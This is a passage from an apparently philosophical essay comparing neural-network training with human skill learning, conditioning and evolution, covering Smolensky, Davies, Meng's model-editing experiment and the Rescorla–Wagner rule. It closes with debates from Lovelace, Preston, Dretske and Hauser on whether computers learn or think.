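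Smolensky answered that the objection applies only to networks with one unit per concept. If a concept is a pattern across many units, it can have parts. He borrowed an example from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a debate that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder would include features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a somewhat different remainder, without the porcelain. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee that vary with context. Smolensky thought these patterns were similar enough to function almost like a symbol that is identical every time.

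He later used a more systematic method, which represents a person in a role by multiplying every number in the person's pattern by every number in the role's. Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). John as subject is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and Mary as object is (0, 0, 0, 1), so John loving Mary is their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1). Mary loving John is (0, 1, 1, 0). The two thoughts now have different patterns, although both were built from the same pattern for Mary. In a realistic network the patterns would be much longer, and no single number would stand for a person or a role.

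This answers the charge that networks cannot represent structure, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network is just processing symbols in an unusual way. Smolensky partly agrees. He grants that a symbolic grammar can specify exactly which sentences a speaker accepts, but denies that the speaker's mind applies that grammar step by step. This is a real difference, though nobody could detect it from the sentences alone.

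The computer scientist John McCarthy, who was trying to program intelligence with logic, asked in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) whether a network could extend what it had learned to take account of something new. One of Smolensky's networks recognised types of room from features such as an oven or a toilet. McCarthy pointed out that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. The network received information about only one room at a time, so it could not represent "between", and its designers might have to start from scratch.

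McCarthy's other example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for a "ch" sound in the modern spelling of Chinese names can apply this at once when reading aloud. McCarthy thought she clearly does not do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections in her brain.

Both examples were fair criticisms of the networks of the time, but language models can now handle them. A user can describe the layout of a house in a sentence, or explain how to pronounce Q, and the model can use the information in its next answer without any change to its weights. Smolensky had expected networks to need something like this. He distinguished knowledge that a system can store quickly as a verbal rule from knowledge that it can build into its weights only through long experience. But McCarthy was right that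 gradual adjustment cannot explain everything, and any comparison between a language model and a skilled person has to include the person's ability to follow instructions.

### Davies's middle notion

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies gave an account of what it would mean for a rule to be at work in a system without being written down. Budding (2025) applies this account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Davies begins with two extremes. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database represents the rule explicitly, while a falling stone merely conforms to a rule.

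Conforming to a rule is easy, because the same behaviour usually fits many rules. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats, but if all the cats in the pictures also have slitted pupils, it also conforms to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils might separate the two rules, but it would only show which one describes the network's behaviour better. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised the same difficulty about people, asking what could make one grammar the one that actually guides a speaker if several describe her sentences equally well and she can state none of them.

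Davies uses "tacit knowledge" in a narrower, technical sense than Polanyi does. For Davies, whether a system has tacit knowledge of a rule depends on what causes its behaviour. It has this knowledge if an internal structure produces all the behaviour the rule covers, whether or not the rule is written anywhere.

Budding explains the conditions using an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The condition of semantic description requires the network's inputs and outputs to stand for something, as words do. An observer can then group the inputs by meaning, for example by putting together all the sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is.

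The main condition, causal systematicity, requires a single mechanism inside the network to produce the answers for all the sentences in such a group. A network that had memorised each sentence separately might give the same answers without meeting this condition. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by intervening on them. Altering a shared mechanism should change the answers to all the sentences about the tower together, whereas altering one memorised sentence should change only that answer.

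The remaining condition, syntactic structure (which is unrelated to grammar here), requires the inputs in a group to share some physical property that switches on the right mechanism. For example, a particular unit might be active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought that networks like Smolensky's fail this last condition. If the pattern for coffee varies with the context, sentences about coffee have no single property in common, so nothing guarantees that they will all engage the same mechanism.

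Budding replies that the condition is stricter than necessary. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings. Budding proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have similar embeddings, even if they share no single feature, provided that the network then processes them in the same way.

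This is a sensible change, because two people can use the same skill even if their brains respond slightly differently to "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". But it makes the condition less informative. A network can treat two very similar inputs quite differently, so similar embeddings do not show a shared mechanism. Most of the support for Budding's case therefore has to come from experiments that interfere with a model.

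### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and whether they could change what the model had stored.

To find the place, they gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and scrambled its activations until it no longer produced "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. Some of the activations that mattered most were in certain modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that these modules work like a lookup table, in which the key is a pattern that stands for the tower and the value is a pattern that carries information about it.

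They then changed the weights of one module so that the key for the Eiffel Tower would bring up a value associated with Rome. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why such a change can spread to other sentences:

new output = old output + match × (value for Rome − value for Paris)

The match measures how closely the current key resembles the one for the Eiffel Tower. If the key is identical, the match is 1 and the module gives the value for Rome. If a rewording of the sentence produces a slightly different key with a match of 0.9, the output moves nine tenths of the way to the value for Rome. If the sentence is about something unrelated and the match is 0, the output does not change.

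The edited model gave the new location in response to the original sentence and usually to rewordings of it, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. Budding also gives an example in which the new location is Berlin, and the model writes that a person walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. Such results are hard to explain if the model memorised each sentence separately. Budding concludes that they are compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

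Budding acknowledges most of the following reasons for caution. Some edits did not carry over to rewordings, and some changed answers that they should not have changed. The same units often take part in many unrelated tasks, so the mechanisms may overlap. More seriously, when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified by the tracing, so the tracing may not show where the relevant mechanism is.

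Hase's result also suggests a different explanation of the edit. Meng and colleagues calculated a new value specifically to make the model answer "Rome". Their success shows that the module can control many answers about the tower, but another part of the model might have been supplying "Paris" before the edit. A stronger test would disable the suspected mechanism and check whether the model loses all its answers about the tower's location and nothing else.

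Even if Budding is right about the Eiffel Tower, a model that has stored the tower's location has something closer to Ryle's "knowing that" than to his "knowing how". Davies's conditions could also apply to a skill, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and Budding cites fairly robust evidence that language models represent grammatical rules. But the Eiffel Tower experiment concerns single facts, so it does not show that a model's ability to write a clear paragraph depends on a mechanism of this kind.

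### The argument that the best abilities have no rules

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) defends nearly the opposite position. Cheng argues that if human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules engineers had collected from human experts. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist and that the valuable abilities of language models are the ones rules cannot capture.

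Cheng supports this with the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves oxen with extraordinary skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed, and so on. Cheng calls this "continuous coupling" and argues that it makes the skill impossible in principle to write down, however long the manual, so an apprentice has to learn it through practice. Cheng compares this with training a language model, where the loss corresponds to the master's corrections.

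The argument about expert systems does not work. Its historical premise is that the expert systems people built were weaker than language models. But a set of rules that fully described a language model would be a new expert system, and by definition it would perform as well as the model. The weakness of the old systems shows only that their builders never found such a set. If the rules can be any length, the network's own arithmetic is already such a set. The rules may well be too long and complicated for people to understand, but that is a problem of quantity, and Cheng rejects quantity as the explanation of tacit knowledge.

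Continuous coupling does not make a skill impossible to describe either. The quantities in Polanyi's bicycle formula all vary continuously, yet the formula fits on one line. Smolensky's equation describes a whole network of units that continuously affect one another. No one would learn to ride or to speak from either, but Cheng needs to show something much stronger, that no description is possible.

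Cheng also claims that rules cannot capture everything a model does, then concludes too quickly that the part they miss is the valuable part. Correct arithmetic and grammar are valuable, and people can state many of their rules. A more plausible claim is that engineers could not have produced a fluent language model by interviewing experts and writing down what they said. This is Polanyi's paradox again, and the history of expert systems supports it.

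Budding's argument is better because an experiment could show it to be wrong for a particular ability. It is also compatible with the more modest version of Cheng's claim. An expert system of the 1980s could easily have stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, so finding something like a rule for it in a language model is little evidence about the abilities that expert systems lacked. Researchers would also have to look for shared mechanisms behind each of those abilities separately, and they might find them for grammar but not for telling a good joke.

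## The views that training is like conditioning, or like evolution

Smolensky and the Dreyfus brothers compared networks with skilled people. Psychologists had long studied simpler kinds of learning in animals, and the mathematics they used to describe them is much closer to gradient descent. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In operant conditioning, an animal learns to repeat actions that bring a reward, as a rat does when it presses a lever for food. Associationists hold that most learning consists of gradually strengthening and weakening such links.

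Other writers think gradient descent does for a model what evolution did for people. On that view, the model's counterpart to a person's own learning happens only after training, when the model is in use.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns on each trial of a conditioning experiment:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

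V is the strength of the link between a signal, such as a tone, and an outcome, such as food. ΔV is the change in V on one trial. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, so it measures how strongly the animal expects the food. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, here 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. α depends on how noticeable the signal is and β depends on the outcome, and both are between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

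Suppose αβ = 0.3 and an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone before giving food. On the first trial V rises from 0 to 0.30. The second trial adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, which brings V to 0.51, and the third brings it to 0.66. The animal learns most when the food is a surprise and almost nothing once it expects the food. If the experimenter then plays the tone without food, λ is 0, the error is negative, and V falls to 0.46.

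The delta rule trains a network with a single layer of weights:

Δwᵢ = η(target − output)xᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on input i, xᵢ is the value of that input, and η is the step size. This rule trained the one-weight network described earlier. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. If an input is 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is the same as ΣV, the target corresponds to λ, and η to αβ. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) quotes Rescorla's judgment that the delta rule is "virtually identical" to the Rescorla–Wagner model.

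Both rules use the total prediction, which explains an effect called blocking. Suppose an animal has heard the tone before food so often that V for the tone is 1. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone and gives the same food. ΣV is already 1, so there is no error, and the animal learns nothing about the light however often it comes before food. In an animal that had never heard the tone, V for each signal would rise by 0.30 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and would end up near 0.5.

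In the 1960s, Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking in rats showed that an animal may learn little from seeing two events together if it already expected the second one. Similarly, a network that already identifies every cat in its training pictures by the ears has little error left from which to learn about the pupils.

The two rules match exactly only for a network with one layer. Suppose food follows the tone alone and the light alone, but never the two together. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would need a V of 1 for each signal and a total of 0 when both are present, which is impossible. A network with another layer can solve the problem with a unit that is active only when both signals are present and has a weight of −2. Back-propagation extends error correction to the weights in earlier layers, so a network with many layers (a deep network) can learn things that the original rule cannot.

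### One mechanism for many tasks

Associationism lost support in the later twentieth century, partly because it seemed too weak to explain language or reasoning. Rothschild argues that deep networks have largely removed this objection. He claims that if today's AI systems are useful models of human learning, they support a modest associationism, in which one gradual, error-driven mechanism is central to learning in many domains.

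His evidence is the range of tasks that researchers have turned into prediction with a known target. Language models predict the next word. To train an image generator, engineers add random noise to pictures and have the network predict the noise. They know what they added, so they can calculate the error. The trained network can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

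Chess is harder because a player finds out only at the end of the game whether the moves were good enough. Temporal-difference learning addresses this problem by training a network to estimate how promising each position is and using later estimates to correct earlier ones. If the network estimates a 50% chance of winning and then, a move later, a 70% chance, training raises the earlier estimate towards 70%. The operator of Michie's matchboxes, by contrast, had to wait until the end of the game to change any beads.

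Other theories of learning are also meant to be general. On a Bayesian account, for example, all learners revise probabilities in light of evidence, but a researcher usually has to specify a different set of hypotheses for each subject area. Rothschild claims that deep learning is more uniform than this, because the same rule changes the weights for pictures, language and chess.

This is a good reply to the objection that gradual error correction is too weak in principle. It is much weaker evidence about how people learn, since a method can work without being the one that brains use. Rothschild leaves the question of whether brains use it to psychology and neuroscience, and accepts that the algorithms that train networks have no known counterpart in the brain.

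He also concedes that gradient descent succeeds in networks with carefully chosen structures, such as ones that use the same weights across a whole picture, and that these structures go well beyond anything in associationist psychology. Gradient descent's success, he grants, doesn't show that babies start without innate biases about number or space, because a general mechanism can work in a mind that already has a lot of structure.

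A language model that works through a problem step by step seems to be doing something more like reasoning than a conditioned reflex. Rothschild accepts this, but says that associationist training can produce a system whose behaviour is not associationist. His comparison is therefore about how a network acquires its abilities, and leaves open what kind of system results. If he is right, something much like drill can produce flexible behaviour, not only the blind habits Ryle expected.

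### Whether nature supplies the answers

Supervised learning trains a system on examples paired with the correct output, such as pictures that people have labelled as cats. The computer scientist Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. He said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature".

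Sutton pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Babies wave their arms and see what happens, and nobody gives them examples of which muscles to move. He thinks animals have basic processes for learning to predict events and for learning by trial and error. A language model instead learns from examples of what a person did in some situation, and he says such examples are not available in normal life.

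Patel objected that children copy adults, and that Arctic peoples could pass on a skill as complicated as seal hunting only by imitation. Sutton accepted the point about seal hunting, but called imitation a small addition to learning by prediction and by trial and error, which people share with other animals.

Rothschild replies that Sutton is probably right about supervised learning in its most direct form, since animals don't get labelled examples in nature. But next-word prediction doesn't need labels either, and an animal's next experience could serve as the target for its prediction, as the next word does for a language model. Some neuroscientists think the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. There is also evidence from dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. Sutton helped to document that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference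 between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, much like the error in temporal-difference learning.

Sutton agrees that animals learn by prediction, so his disagreement with Rothschild is partly about what to call supervised learning. But Sutton also identifies a real difference. An animal predicts what the world will do, often in response to its own actions, and keeps learning from the results. During next-word training, a language model predicts text that has already been written, and its predictions don't affect what comes next. Once the model is in use, its predictions become its replies, and there is no correct next word to compare them with. Sutton's objection applies less to training by reward, where the model's score depends on what it produced.

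### Gradient descent as evolution

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman thinks people have been using the wrong analogy. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, he compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. In-context learning is when a trained model gets better at a task by using what is in its input, while its weights stay the same. For example, a user might show a model three messages in an invented code, with their translations, and ask it to translate a fourth.

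The comparison to evolution would explain several ways in which training looks unlike human learning. Training a language model takes far more text than anyone could read, but evolution also drew on the experience of countless ancestors. A person can learn a card game from a short explanation, and a language model can often do the same within a conversation, although teaching it the game by gradient descent would take many examples. Training a network on one skill can also ruin its performance on another. This rarely happens to a person, but a species can lose an ability as it evolves, as some cave fish lost their sight.

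Evolution and gradient descent are also connected mathematically. Buckman notes that, under some assumptions, natural selection changes the traits of a population in the direction that most increases fitness, much as gradient descent changes weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. Selection could also train the one-weight network, without anyone calculating a gradient. The network's weight started at 0.5, with a loss of 2. Suppose someone makes two altered copies, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Their losses are 2.42 and 1.62, so the copy with 0.6 survives and becomes the parent of the next two. After ten such generations, the weight reaches 1.5, the value that gradient descent approaches.

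The two methods differ much more when there are a million weights. Testing an altered copy gives only one number, the loss, which doesn't show which of the million changes helped. Back-propagation gives a separate correction for every weight, even from a single example. Natural selection uses even less information. An animal may live for years and do millions of things, but selection depends only on how many surviving offspring it leaves. Next-word training, by contrast, produces an error for every word in the text.

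A generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps during its life, but the next generation inherits none of the results through its genes. In gradient descent, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses this difference to argue against people who expect AI abilities to leap ahead because human abilities once did.

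Genomes and weights also hold different kinds of information. No one is born knowing that Paris is the capital of France, but a language model can state this at the start of a conversation because training has stored the fact in its weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises Patel's similar argument that evolution has to fit everything into 3 gigabytes of DNA and so provides a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Buckman acknowledges the problem and suggests that developers may be packing more information into weights than biology has packed into DNA.

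A model gets its facts from text that people wrote after learning things during their lives. Next-word training therefore supplies some of what a person gets from her genes and some of what she gets from school, which no single human process does. In a post that MarketNews reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this first stage of training "our crappy evolution" and argues that it is a practical way to avoid starting from scratch. This version of the comparison is easier to defend because it requires only that evolution and training both provide a starting point, even if they work differently.

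Buckman's comparison between in-context learning and human learning has a different weakness. What a model picks up in a conversation is available only while the text remains in its input, whereas a person who learns French can still speak it years later because learning has changed the connections in her brain. In-context learning seems closer to how a person uses information she is holding in mind.

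### Two ways of learning in one network

Many psychologists distinguish a quick kind of learning, in which people work out rules from information they hold in mind, from a slow kind, which builds up through trial and error. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare the quick kind to learning in context and the slow kind to learning in weights.

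The best order for examples seems to depend on which kind of learning a task requires. In an earlier study, people sorted items into two categories. When a simple rule separated the categories, people learned better if the examples of each category were grouped together. Otherwise, they learned better if the examples were mixed. Both effects were modest. Psychologists call the grouped order "blocked", but this is unrelated to blocking in conditioning.

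Russin and colleagues gave small networks a similar task. Each item stood for a line with one of eight lengths and one of eight angles. Each network saw 32 of the 64 possible items with their categories. In the rule-based version, one feature decided the category; for example, short lines might belong to A and long lines to B. In the other version, the category depended on length and angle together.

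They first tested networks that could learn only by changing their weights. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that these networks classified at least 97.9% of the studied items correctly after mixed training in both versions of the task, but only 50% after grouped training. In grouped training, the weight changes for one category overwrote what the networks had learned about the other, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

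The researchers then trained networks to learn in context, using 12,000 other rule-based tasks, always with grouped examples. They froze the weights and presented new tasks entirely in the input. On rule-based tasks, the networks classified 99.1% of unfamiliar items correctly when the examples were grouped and 88.9% when they were mixed. On tasks without a simple rule, the scores fell to 70.9% with grouped examples and 62.8% with mixed ones.

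Finally, the researchers allowed both kinds of learning at once. When a task followed a simple rule and its examples were grouped, the networks made few errors from the start, so their weights hardly changed. When the task had no simple rule, they made many errors, which caused large changes to the weights, and the order of examples had the opposite effect. The networks classified all the studied items correctly after mixed training but only 61.8% after grouped training. A single network could therefore show both patterns found in people.

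Another task tested whether learners could combine things they learned separately. In an earlier experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined the column and the type of animal determined the row, or the other way round. They studied 9 of the 25 combinations and then had to place the other 16. Someone who knows the column for blue and the row for alligators can place a blue alligator without having seen one before.

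Networks that learned only by changing their weights did poorly on the new combinations. Russin and colleagues also tested networks trained to learn in context and two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which received the nine examples as text.

| Learner | Grouped examples | Mixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| People who generalised to new combinations | 81% (47 of 58) | 60% (36 of 60) |
| New combinations correct: small networks, in context | 100% | 23.3% |
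| New combinations correct: Llama 2 | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| New combinations correct: GPT-3.5 | 96.3% | 78.8% |

When the researchers rotated the grid so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, the small networks and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right in context, and Llama 2 got about 24%.

The small networks did better with grouped examples because all their practice tasks had used them. In a control experiment, Russin and colleagues had a network practise on rotated grids instead, and it then learned rotated grids well in context but did poorly on ordinary ones. These results show that one system can produce both human patterns, but they don't explain why people have them. The language model results are more persuasive because nobody designed the models' training to produce this effect, although the difference for GPT-3.5 on its own was not statistically significant.

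A further experiment made it harder for the networks to use the examples in their input, to simulate giving people more to hold in mind. The networks learned more slowly and made more errors. But they did better when the researchers later tested them without the examples, because the errors had caused larger changes to their weights. Earlier studies had found that people also learn more slowly but remember better later when they have more to hold in mind. The explanation for the networks resembles blocking, in that when a network can work out the answer from its input, there is little error left to change its weights.

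Russin and colleagues suggest that a network's in-context learning corresponds to an explicit, verbal system in people, and that its learning through weight changes corresponds to an implicit, procedural one. They did not measure awareness, so their results don't settle whether people can learn complex rules unconsciously.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested both transformers and people, with 530 people across their experiments. On each trial, the learner saw a picture surrounded by a ring of other pictures and numbers, and had to choose a number. The learner could memorise the number for each picture, or notice that the answer was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring.

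People who trained on a wide variety of pictures usually found the rule. They scored 85.7% on new pictures but about 7% when they had to rely on memory, where guessing would give 10%. When a few pictures dominated the training, people scored 17% on new pictures and 97% from memory. The networks switched strategies at about the same level of repetition.

The order of training affected people and networks differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later were better at using the rule than people trained in the opposite order, and they remembered individual pictures just as well. The networks tended to lose whichever strategy they had learned first.

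This is compatible with the results of Russin and colleagues, because a network's examples can be ordered both within a single input and across the training updates that change its weights. Russin's networks learned rules best when related examples were grouped within the input, while grouping them across training caused forgetting whenever the errors were large. People presumably have only one order, since the examples they hold in mind are also the ones changing their brains.

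### Which comparison fits which phase

A language model's training usually begins with next-word prediction. Conditioning is a good comparison for how the weights change in this phase, because each error leads to a small correction. Evolution is a better comparison for how much the model can already do after this phase, before its first conversation.

Developers then often train the model with rewards, which is close to operant conditioning. Training with rewards is also somewhat more like natural selection than next-word training is, because a long answer may receive only one score. But gradient descent still calculates a separate correction for each weight.

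A model in use can follow a new instruction or pick up a pattern from examples, much as a person works with information she is holding in mind. But a person can then practise what she has just understood until it becomes a lasting skill, as Polanyi's learner driver did with the manual. A model that works out a rule during a conversation will not have it in its weights afterwards unless developers train it on that conversation.

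## The view that the computer is a tool and does not learn

Anyone who compares training with practice, conditioning or evolution assumes that a network learns, or at least acquires abilities as a learner does. Some philosophers reject this. They think a computer is a tool, like a screwdriver or a dishwasher, and that anyone who says a network has learned to recognise cats is speaking loosely. They have several arguments, some much better than others.

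### Lovelace on originality

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In a passage that Turing quotes, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew which operations to go through. She expected it to prevent the mistakes astronomers made in calculating the moon's motion.

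Turing's best-known reply to Lovelace answers a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and leaves her own claim unanswered. Turing said that machines surprised him often, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of facts at once. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from the old ones. But Turing wrote the program, so he knew how to order the machine to do this, and Lovelace could have been just as surprised by the results without changing her mind.

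Training is a harder case for Lovelace, because people can order a machine to adjust its weights until it can tell cats from dogs, without knowing a procedure for telling them apart. If her principle is that people must know the method behind everything a machine does, trained networks are a counterexample.

A weaker principle is that whatever a network does follows from the code, examples and starting weights that people gave it. This is true, but a child's abilities also follow from things she didn't choose, such as her genes and her teachers. Turing asked whether anyone could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

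Learning does not require originality. A pupil who memorises the French irregular verbs has learned them, even though her teacher already knew them all. Even if Lovelace was right and a network isn't creative, it might still learn. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her words don't rule this out. Hartree had suggested that engineers might build something like a conditioned reflex into electronic equipment, as a basis for learning.

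### Preston on replacing an activity

The philosopher John Preston, in *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, argues that a machine can take over a job without doing what people did. When someone runs a dishwasher, the plates end up clean although nobody has washed up, and what happens inside the machine isn't what people used to do at the sink. In Preston's view, a calculator likewise gives people the answer to a sum without anyone, or anything, having calculated it. He calls such machines "replacing-technologies". A nuclear bomb is not one, because no number of unaided people could produce a nuclear explosion and there is therefore no human activity for it to replace.

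Preston thinks an accident of language makes it harder to see that computers are tools. When Turing was writing, a "computer" was a person who did computations. If the new machines had been called EDMs, for "electronic digital machines", people might now think of EDMs as devices that computers, meaning people, use. Preston also says that people describe a machine in mental terms when it replaces thinking, and when they don't know how it works or find the full explanation too long. Nobody is tempted to say that a car's engine management system thinks, though it is also a computer.

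This is a good reason not to rely on the way people talk. But a machine can replace an activity and also perform it. A new cashier who replaces an old one does the same job. Preston therefore needs to show that the process in the machine is the wrong kind.

Preston argues that a computer's operations, however intelligent they look, consist of purely mechanical steps, such as reading a symbol, erasing it and writing another. Human actions, he says, consist of smaller actions. Someone washing up picks up a plate, scrubs it and rinses it, and she does each of these things on purpose. He concludes that a more complex computer would only perform more mechanical steps, and that no number of them could amount to thought.

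The obvious objection is that scrubbing a plate also involves nerve cells firing, and nobody fires a nerve cell on purpose. Preston could reply that the nerve cells belong to the person's body and their firing isn't part of her action. This distinction is reasonable, but it applies equally well to computers. A chess program evaluates a move by evaluating the possible replies to it, and no single transistor evaluates a reply. Someone who counts transistors switching as part of the computer's action, but not nerve cells firing as part of the person's, has assumed the difference that Preston wanted to prove.

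Turing had compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. People find a mechanical explanation for some of what the brain does, strip that part away as not being the real mind, and find another skin underneath. Eventually they may reach the real mind, or they may find nothing inside the last skin. Turing admitted that this was not a convincing argument. Still, for his contrast with machines to work, Preston would have to establish that people have a real mind left once everything mechanical is stripped away.

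Preston has another argument that doesn't depend on parts. People say that a computer is searching or waiting, but not that it hopes, regrets or reconsiders. All these words apply to a person, since anyone who can search for something can also hope to find it. Preston takes the narrower range used for computers as a sign that people aren't speaking seriously. This is convincing for calculators but less so for language models, because a user can ask a model to reconsider its answer and it will often produce a better one. Preston would presumably say that the model has only produced what reconsidering would have produced. He may be right, but he can't support this by pointing to a narrow range of words, since people now ask computers to reconsider.

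### Whether a calculator adds

The philosopher Fred Dretske also denied that computers think, but on different grounds. Preston holds that nobody calculates when a person uses a calculator. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, distinguishes what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. A carpenter fixes a shelf with a screwdriver, but the screwdriver only turns. Similarly, a person can do a sum with a calculator, but the calculator only manipulates electrical impulses. People have assigned numerical meanings to the impulses, which are irrelevant to the machine.

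What a circuit computes can depend on the meanings people assign to its voltages, because nothing in the circuit determines which meanings to use. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If engineers decide that high means "true", the circuit computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If they decide that low means "true", the same circuit computes "or", because the output is low whenever at least one input is low.

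Dretske thought computers lack a causal connection to the things their symbols describe, as the philosopher Larry Hauser explains in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993). The sight or sound of real dogs can prompt a person to think that dogs are animals, whereas a computer can store the sentence "dogs are animals" even if no dog has ever had any effect on it. Dretske's objection was not that computers lack some particular skill. When he made the same case in *Machines and the mental* (1985), he remarked that he lacked plenty of skills himself and was still a rational agent.

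Hauser disagrees with Dretske and defends his calculator, which he calls Cal, with a short argument:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people accept the premises when they aren't thinking about the conclusion. Hauser tries to show that each reason for denying that Cal really calculates would also exclude people, or would make it impossible to tell whether other people think. Against Dretske, he points out that a person blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard. Numbers are even harder for Dretske's view to explain, because nobody has ever seen one. If meaning two by "2" requires only an ability to count things, Hauser thinks Cal could meet that requirement by counting how often someone presses its keys.

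*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) includes the computer scientist William Rapaport's comments on Hauser's argument, made at a conference in 1991, and Hauser's reply. Rapaport notes that an ordinary calculator can't count key presses. He suggests instead that Cal connects the numerals on its buttons with numbers inside it, but he admits that these inner numbers are arguably just more numerals. If so, Cal connects its numerals only with other numerals inside the machine, and Dretske's complaint still holds.

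Dretske's argument has less force against trained networks. A network that sorts photographs from a camera responds differently when a cat walks past, so its output has the sort of connection with cats that Cal's numerals lack. A language model trained only on text has a less direct connection, through people who saw cats and wrote about them, but a blind person learns much of what she knows about red in the same way. Dretske's other requirement, that the symbols must be relevant to the system that manipulates them, is harder for a network to meet.

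Hauser also considers the objection that thinking requires consciousness. He replies that nobody can check whether anyone else is conscious, so people can't be using consciousness to decide what thinks. But thinking might require something that people don't check for, just as a genuine coin has to come from the mint even though shopkeepers judge coins by how they look.

Another objection is that a calculator can do only one thing, while a mind has many connected abilities. Hauser imagines a laptop that works out sums by the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal doesn't, just because the laptop can also run other programs.

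The procedure does seem to matter. In *Computationalism*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich (1990) compares two devices that both answer 28 when someone enters 4 × 7. One adds four sevens, while the other looks up the answer in a table, which somebody could fill in only by already knowing the products or working them out. Dietrich says only the first device multiplies. Preston, who distinguishes process from product, is right that the correct answer doesn't show which process produced it, but the relevant difference here is between two machines.

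Dietrich goes further. He assumes that thinking is computation and argues that, if so, computers' states are about things in just the way people's thoughts are. He accepts an awkward consequence of this assumption, that neither people nor computers make decisions by an act of will.

Rapaport's solution is that "thinking" covers a range. In a minimal sense, anything with at least one mental ability thinks, so Cal thinks, but this is not very exciting. In a maximal sense, thinking requires most of the abilities people have, and Cal doesn't come close. Rapaport then asks how simple a thing can be and still think in the minimal sense. A calculator that could only add 2 and 3 might qualify. He is more reluctant to include a card with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and suggests that the boundary lies between devices that carry out a procedure and things that only have an answer written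 on them.

Hauser replies that a difference of degree is not a difference of meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. He also objects that the maximal sense would exclude his cat, who knows where her food bowl is but could not hold a conversation.

Hauser is persuasive about the cat, but his case for Cal depends on saying that Cal "follows" the same procedure as a person. Cal does more than conform to the rules of arithmetic, because its circuits go through the steps. But someone adding on paper can notice that she forgot to carry a one, and go back. Cal can't do anything like this, so it is fair to say that it calculates only in Rapaport's minimal sense.

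### Training without learning

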